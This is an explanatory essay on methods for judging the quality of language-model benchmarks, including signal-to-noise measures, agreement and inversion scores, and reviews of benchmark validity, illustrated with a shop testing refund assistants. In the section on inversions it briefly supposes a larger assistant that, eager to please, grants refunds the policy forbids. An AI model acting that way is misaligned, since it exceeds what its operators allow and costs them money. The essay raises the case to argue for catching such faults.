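OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench needed hundreds of reviews by experienced engineers. Analysing the scores that models have already received costs much less. Those scores can show whether a benchmark distinguishes between models, whether its results are steady, and whether it ranks models similarly to other benchmarks. Some researchers have turned these properties into formulas, while others have read through benchmarks to see what they measure. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same benchmark.

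### Signal and noise

Before training a large model, developers often train small ones on several candidate datasets, test them on a benchmark and pick the dataset that did best. This works only if large models trained on the same data would finish in the same order. *Signal and Noise* measures this with decision accuracy, the share of pairs of datasets that small and large models put in the same order. Guessing gives 50%. (Decision accuracy is Kendall's rank correlation on another scale, so 90% corresponds to a correlation of 0.8.)

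The researchers define signal and noise as follows:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score of all models

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores at its last few checkpoints / average of those scores

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Scores vary between checkpoints even near the end of training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters, accuracy on the harder part of ARC varied within a 1.7-point range.

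Suppose three small models score 40%, 50% and 60% on a benchmark, so the signal is 20/50 = 0.4. The last five checkpoints of the middle model score 48%, 50%, 52%, 49% and 51%. Their standard deviation is about 1.6 points, so the noise is 1.6/50 = 0.032 and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 13. On a second benchmark with the same noise, the three models score 48%, 50% and 52%. The ratio there is only 2.5, and the gap between the best and worst models is no larger than the range of the middle model's checkpoint scores.

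The researchers took models that an earlier project had trained on 25 datasets, and used the smaller ones, with 60 to 750 million parameters, to predict the ranking of those with a billion. The ratio of signal to noise predicted a benchmark's decision accuracy better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.79, which accounts for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks. A correlation doesn't prove that raising the ratio would improve decisions, so the researchers also tried three ways of raising it.

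They first dropped noisy parts of a benchmark. Using only the 16 of 57 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. On AutoBencher, a benchmark written by a language model, keeping only the best six subjects raised it by 5 points. They suggest that a low ratio may also be a sign of faulty questions, because ten of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about seven would be expected to overlap by chance, and ten or more would overlap about one time in 13.

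The second change was to average a model's scores over its last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one. This raised the decision accuracy of the average over all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%.

The third change had the largest effect. The researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, in bits per byte of text, instead of checking whether the model's answer was right. Under ordinary accuracy, a small model scores zero on a hard problem whether it was close or far off, while the new measure distinguishes the two cases. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 and decision accuracy rose from 46%, slightly worse than guessing, to 77%. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of all the benchmarks.

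Bits per byte is a tool for developers. It requires access to the model's probabilities, and a model can assign a high probability to the reference answer without being able to produce it. The researchers also limit their claims to predicting the performance of large models from small ones, and to noise from training. They didn't study noise from prompts or other test settings.

### Agreement, separation and inversions

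The shop is buying a finished model and has no checkpoints to compare. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, propose three measures that need only finished models:

- Agreement is the average Kendall correlation between a benchmark's ranking of models and the rankings from other benchmarks in the same field.
- Separation is the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their average, multiplied by the square root of the share of pairs that differ by more than 2 points.
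- Alignment is e^(−12r), where r is the inversion rate. An inversion occurs when a larger model fails a question that a smaller model from the same family answers correctly. An inversion rate of 1% gives an alignment of 0.89, and a rate of 12% gives 0.24.

The overall score gives agreement and separation a weight of 30% each and alignment 40%. Qian and colleagues tested 15 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, using 11 models from four families. These are five of the results:

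| Benchmark | Agreement | Separation | Alignment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

AIME 2024 had the best overall score of the 15 benchmarks and the worst agreement. This is possible because Qian and colleagues rescale agreement before weighting it, so the whole range from 0.52 to 0.79 changes the overall score by only 0.04.

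AIME's other two scores also overstate its quality. One problem is worth more than 3 points, so any difference between two models counts as meaningful separation, even if it comes from a lucky answer. The alignment measure favours hard problems with open answers. If two models both guess among three options, the smaller one will be right and the larger one wrong (an inversion) 22% of the time. If both fail every problem, there are no inversions, and the weakest model on AIME scored 0%.

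Qian and colleagues then kept about 35% of the questions, choosing those with few inversions and strong separation. Stability in this table is the average correlation between rankings from repeated random samples of the questions.

| Questions | Correlation with full ranking | Stability | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Random selection | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
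| Selected by the measures | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

The short version ranks models much as the full one does, but a random selection does nearly as well. The improvement is in stability and separation, which is unsurprising because the short version leaves out questions on which small models beat large ones. Average scores also changed, with Qwen3 32B rising from 69.1% to 92.3% and the smallest DeepSeek model falling from 28.5% to 15.2%. The shop therefore couldn't read the new scores as success rates.

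A ranking can become more stable without becoming more accurate. With the strictest filter on inversions, stability reached a perfect 1.00, but the correlation with the full ranking fell to 0.87.

Qian and colleagues also checked three models that they had not used to compute the measures. On average, these models' ranks changed by one place out of 14 between the full and short versions. This is encouraging, but the three share their architecture with models that the researchers did use, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of model.

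### Three projects named BenchBench

Researchers already commonly tested a new benchmark by checking whether it ranks models much as established ones do. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) call this practice benchmark agreement testing. They released BenchBench, a software package for running the comparison, and a leaderboard that ranks benchmarks by their agreement with others. *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, which presents the same work, analyzes over 40 benchmarks and reports that choices researchers often overlook can significantly change the result, so two benchmarks may seem to agree in one paper and disagree in another.

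A second package, *BenchBench* (2024), comes from the Social Foundations of Computation department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. It checks how much the rankings in multi-task benchmarks depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as adding a weak model to the comparison.

The third project ranks language models as makers of benchmarks. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, describe this procedure:

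1. Summarise an existing benchmark in a "domain card" that lists its topics, typical terms and language. The four starting benchmarks cover computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs.
2. Have six models, the designers, each write a set of questions from the card, with quotas for topics, formats, difficulty and deliberately tricky items.
3. Have ten models answer every question. Programs check the answers where possible, and an LLM judge grades the rest, about 22%.
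4. Remove questions that are ambiguous, have a wrong answer key or break the rules.

Of 16,669 questions, 14,893 remained after removals. Zheng and colleagues then measured each designer's share of removed questions and how well it had followed the quotas. They calculated each question's discrimination, which is the correlation between answering it correctly and doing well on the rest of the set. A question that strong and weak models answer correctly equally often has a discrimination near zero. They also checked whether the new questions preserved the usual ranking of models, and whether models did better on questions written by a model from their own company.

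| Designer | Average discrimination | Questions removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.301 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.205 | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.213 | 7.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.241 | 10.9% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 0.209 | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.189 | 14.1% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that writing good questions is partly a separate skill from answering them, because the rank correlation between the two was only 0.37. They also found that designers that wrote more invalid questions tended to write less discriminating questions (a correlation of −0.62). Both conclusions are plausible, but six designers are too few to establish either. Random rankings of six models would give a correlation of at least 0.37 about one time in four, and the second correlation weakens to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini.

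The ranking of the designers also depends on the subject. Qwen3-Next is last in the table, but it wrote the most discriminating questions for computer science in Chinese. A company that wants a model to write tests should therefore try several models on its own subject.

Two people checked a sample of 146 questions by hand, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in 5 (3.4%). They hardly agreed about lesser faults such as ambiguity, so the check doesn't show how common those are. An earlier system for writing benchmarks did somewhat worse. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) reports that 6 of 80 questions had a wrong answer key or no correct option. An LLM judge caught only three of them, so filtering with a judge probably leaves some bad questions in.

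Preserving a known ranking is also a weak test if the designer can adjust the benchmark's questions until the familiar models come out in the right order. *EvalBuilder*, which also has language models build benchmarks, therefore reports agreement separately for pairs of models that the builder could see and pairs with at least one model it couldn't.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started from the question of what a benchmark should measure, which no one had to answer to compute these statistics. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in their titles or abstracts. GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. The reviewers then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

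| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Define the ability they test | 78.2% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Choose tasks only because they were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Choose some tasks for that reason | Another 27.0% |
| Estimate uncertainty or use statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Compare results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Give evidence that the benchmark measures the ability | 53.4% |

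Of the papers that gave a definition, 47.8% defined a contested concept, such as "harmlessness". Two benchmarks for harmlessness could therefore rank models differently without either being wrong.

These figures describe what papers report, and a benchmark can measure the right thing even if its paper doesn't argue that it does. Reviewers also had to use judgment. A second reviewer read 46 of the papers, and agreement was moderate, at 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The search ended in 2024 and left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so many of today's agent benchmarks are missing.

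Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight parts, which the shop could apply to its refund test.

| Advice | For the shop |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Decide whether "handling a refund" includes calming an angry customer |
| Measure only that ability | Don't fail a correct refund because the reply has the wrong format |
| Choose representative tasks | Sample from all the requests that customers send |
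| Admit the limits of reused data | If some cases come from τ-bench, list their known flaws |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some cases private |
| Use statistics to compare models | Report a margin of error with every score |
| Analyse errors | Read the failures and sort them by cause |
| Justify the benchmark | Explain why passing these cases should predict good service |

Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to meet every item. They ask its creators to explain the ones they skip.

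Their own example is GSM8K, which they consider a generally valid test of school mathematics, though less clearly one of logical reasoning. They suspect that contamination has raised its scores. GSM8K looked almost useless for small models on the signal-to-noise measure. AIME, by contrast, came first in the statistical ranking by Qian and colleagues, but Bean and colleagues cite it as an example of an unrepresentative sample. Contestants can't use calculators, so AIME's problems use convenient numbers, and a good score doesn't predict how well a model handles awkward ones.

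### Seeing what a benchmark covers

Checking whether the tasks are representative means reading them, and a large collection has tens of thousands. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for this. A user describes a need in ordinary words, and a language model writes a few example questions that would test it. The tool then searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark collections for similar ones, and a judge model removes the obviously irrelevant results. A search takes about five seconds.

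When Diddee and colleagues searched for tasks about writing a function in Python, the judge rated 87% of the retrieved items as relevant, compared with 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A high score for "programming" in these collections is therefore mostly evidence about a few languages. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a similar effort that sorted 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks by content and also found that names and descriptions can hide what a benchmark contains.

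Diddee and colleagues also looked for benchmarks that claim to test the same thing but rank models differently. They tested eight models on an existing benchmark and on items their tool had retrieved for the same purpose, allowing for the difference in size. Some rankings matched well and others reversed. On questions about Hinduism, the best models on a multiple-choice test could rank near the bottom on items that asked them to complete a passage. A buyer would learn more from reading the items than from averaging the two rankings, because one format may be much closer to the buyer's intended product.

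Ten practitioners made 4,260 judgments of whether the retrieved items were relevant, and they often rated relevance lower than the judge model did. For needs that already had a dedicated benchmark, the practitioners' average rating was 0.58 and the judge's was 0.88. The comparison of programming languages relied on the judge alone, so its exact percentages are uncertain. However, a plain keyword search showed the same pattern, so the search method is unlikely to have caused the gaps.

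### Where the statistics go wrong

Scoring benchmarks by how well their rankings agree favours benchmarks that resemble one another. Suppose four refund tests all use polite, well-organised customers, and the shop writes a fifth with customers who forget their order numbers. If some assistants are much better at asking for missing details, the fifth test will rank them differently and get a low agreement score, although it is the most realistic of the five. Stability scores raise a related problem. According to the Max Planck researchers (Social Foundations of Computation), the more diverse a benchmark's tasks are, the more its ranking changes for irrelevant reasons. Choosing benchmarks for stable rankings therefore favours those with similar tasks.

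Qian and colleagues acknowledge that using benchmarks to judge benchmarks is circular. They reply that they compare each benchmark with several widely used ones and add two measures that don't depend on other benchmarks. This protects against one bad reference, but not against a fault that all the references share.

Psychologists use a better safeguard, which checks for disagreement as well as agreement. A test should correlate with tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and much less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If the shop's test ranks assistants in the same order as a mathematics test does, it may be measuring mostly general ability rather than skill with refunds. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to AI benchmarks, after excluding those whose rankings are too unreliable to compare.

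Removing questions that cause inversions assumes that we know which model should win. Qian and colleagues reply that they assume an order only within each family, where the larger model is usually better. That is more reasonable than ranking all models in advance, but real exceptions can still occur. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks. If a larger assistant is more eager to please and grants refunds that the policy forbids, the cases that expose this will count as inversions, and deleting them would hide the fault that the shop most needs to find. It would be safer to have a person check the questions that cause inversions, since some of them will also have wrong answer keys.

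A benchmark can do well on all these measures and still test the wrong thing. The shop's 100 written questions about its refund policy could score well on all of them without testing whether a system can handle refunds. A consistent error can also look like signal. Ungraded conversations created a 13-point gap between HAL's scaffolds, and a measure of separation would have counted that gap in the benchmark's favour.

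The most direct way to check a benchmark's validity is to compare its ranking with real outcomes. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models forecast the effects of changes to a company, compares its ranking of 12 models with how well they forecast the effects of changes that really took place. The rank correlation was 0.92, and the benchmark picked the better forecaster in 89% of pairs. Ranking models by price did so in 67%, and a popular leaderboard based on public votes did so in 60%. The correlation is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.92, and leaving out two changes at American banks lowers it to 0.73. Even a correlation of 0.73 would be better evidence of validity than close agreement with another benchmark.

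### What carries over to agents

Researchers have demonstrated most of these methods only on sets of questions. *Signal and Noise* uses benchmarks that test knowledge, mathematics and short programs. Qian and colleagues included no programming tasks, and each question in the 2026 BenchBench calls for a single reply.

Comparing signal with noise should also work for agent benchmarks, although an evaluator would measure the noise by repeating runs instead of comparing checkpoints. If scores vary by up to ten points between runs, as they did on *AgBench*, the spread of scores across agents must be much wider than that for the benchmark to rank them reliably. Averaging repeated runs is the equivalent of averaging checkpoints. Bits per byte is much harder to adapt, because an agent can reach the right result by many routes and no single text is the correct answer.

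Inversions need the most care because they can arise by chance. Suppose a stronger assistant resolves a certain dispute 70% of the time and a weaker one 50% of the time. If each tries it once, the weaker one will succeed while the stronger one fails in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of comparisons. The alignment score would be 0.17, well below the 0.4 that Qian and colleagues treat as a sign of significant problems, even though nothing is wrong with the task. Comparing success rates over many runs would avoid this but cost many times as much. Chance may also have affected the original study, since its main text describes answers generated without randomness but its appendix lists a temperature of 0.7.

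Agreement between rankings can in principle be measured for agents, but there are often too few agents to measure it well. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compares two ways of scoring agents, the plain average and a statistical estimate of ability, by how well each matches the scores that other sources report for the same models. The estimate matched better on every benchmark, but some benchmarks had only six or seven models, so the study does not establish an advantage on any one of them. The scores from other sources may also share the benchmark's faults.

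The checklist from Bean and colleagues transfers most easily to agent tasks, because its questions about definitions, sampling and errors apply to any test. It doesn't cover whether the environment resets between attempts or whether an agent can reach the answers, but the Agentic Benchmark Checklist does. A search tool like the one from Diddee and colleagues could also find agent tasks by their descriptions, but the user would still need to see the environment and the grader.
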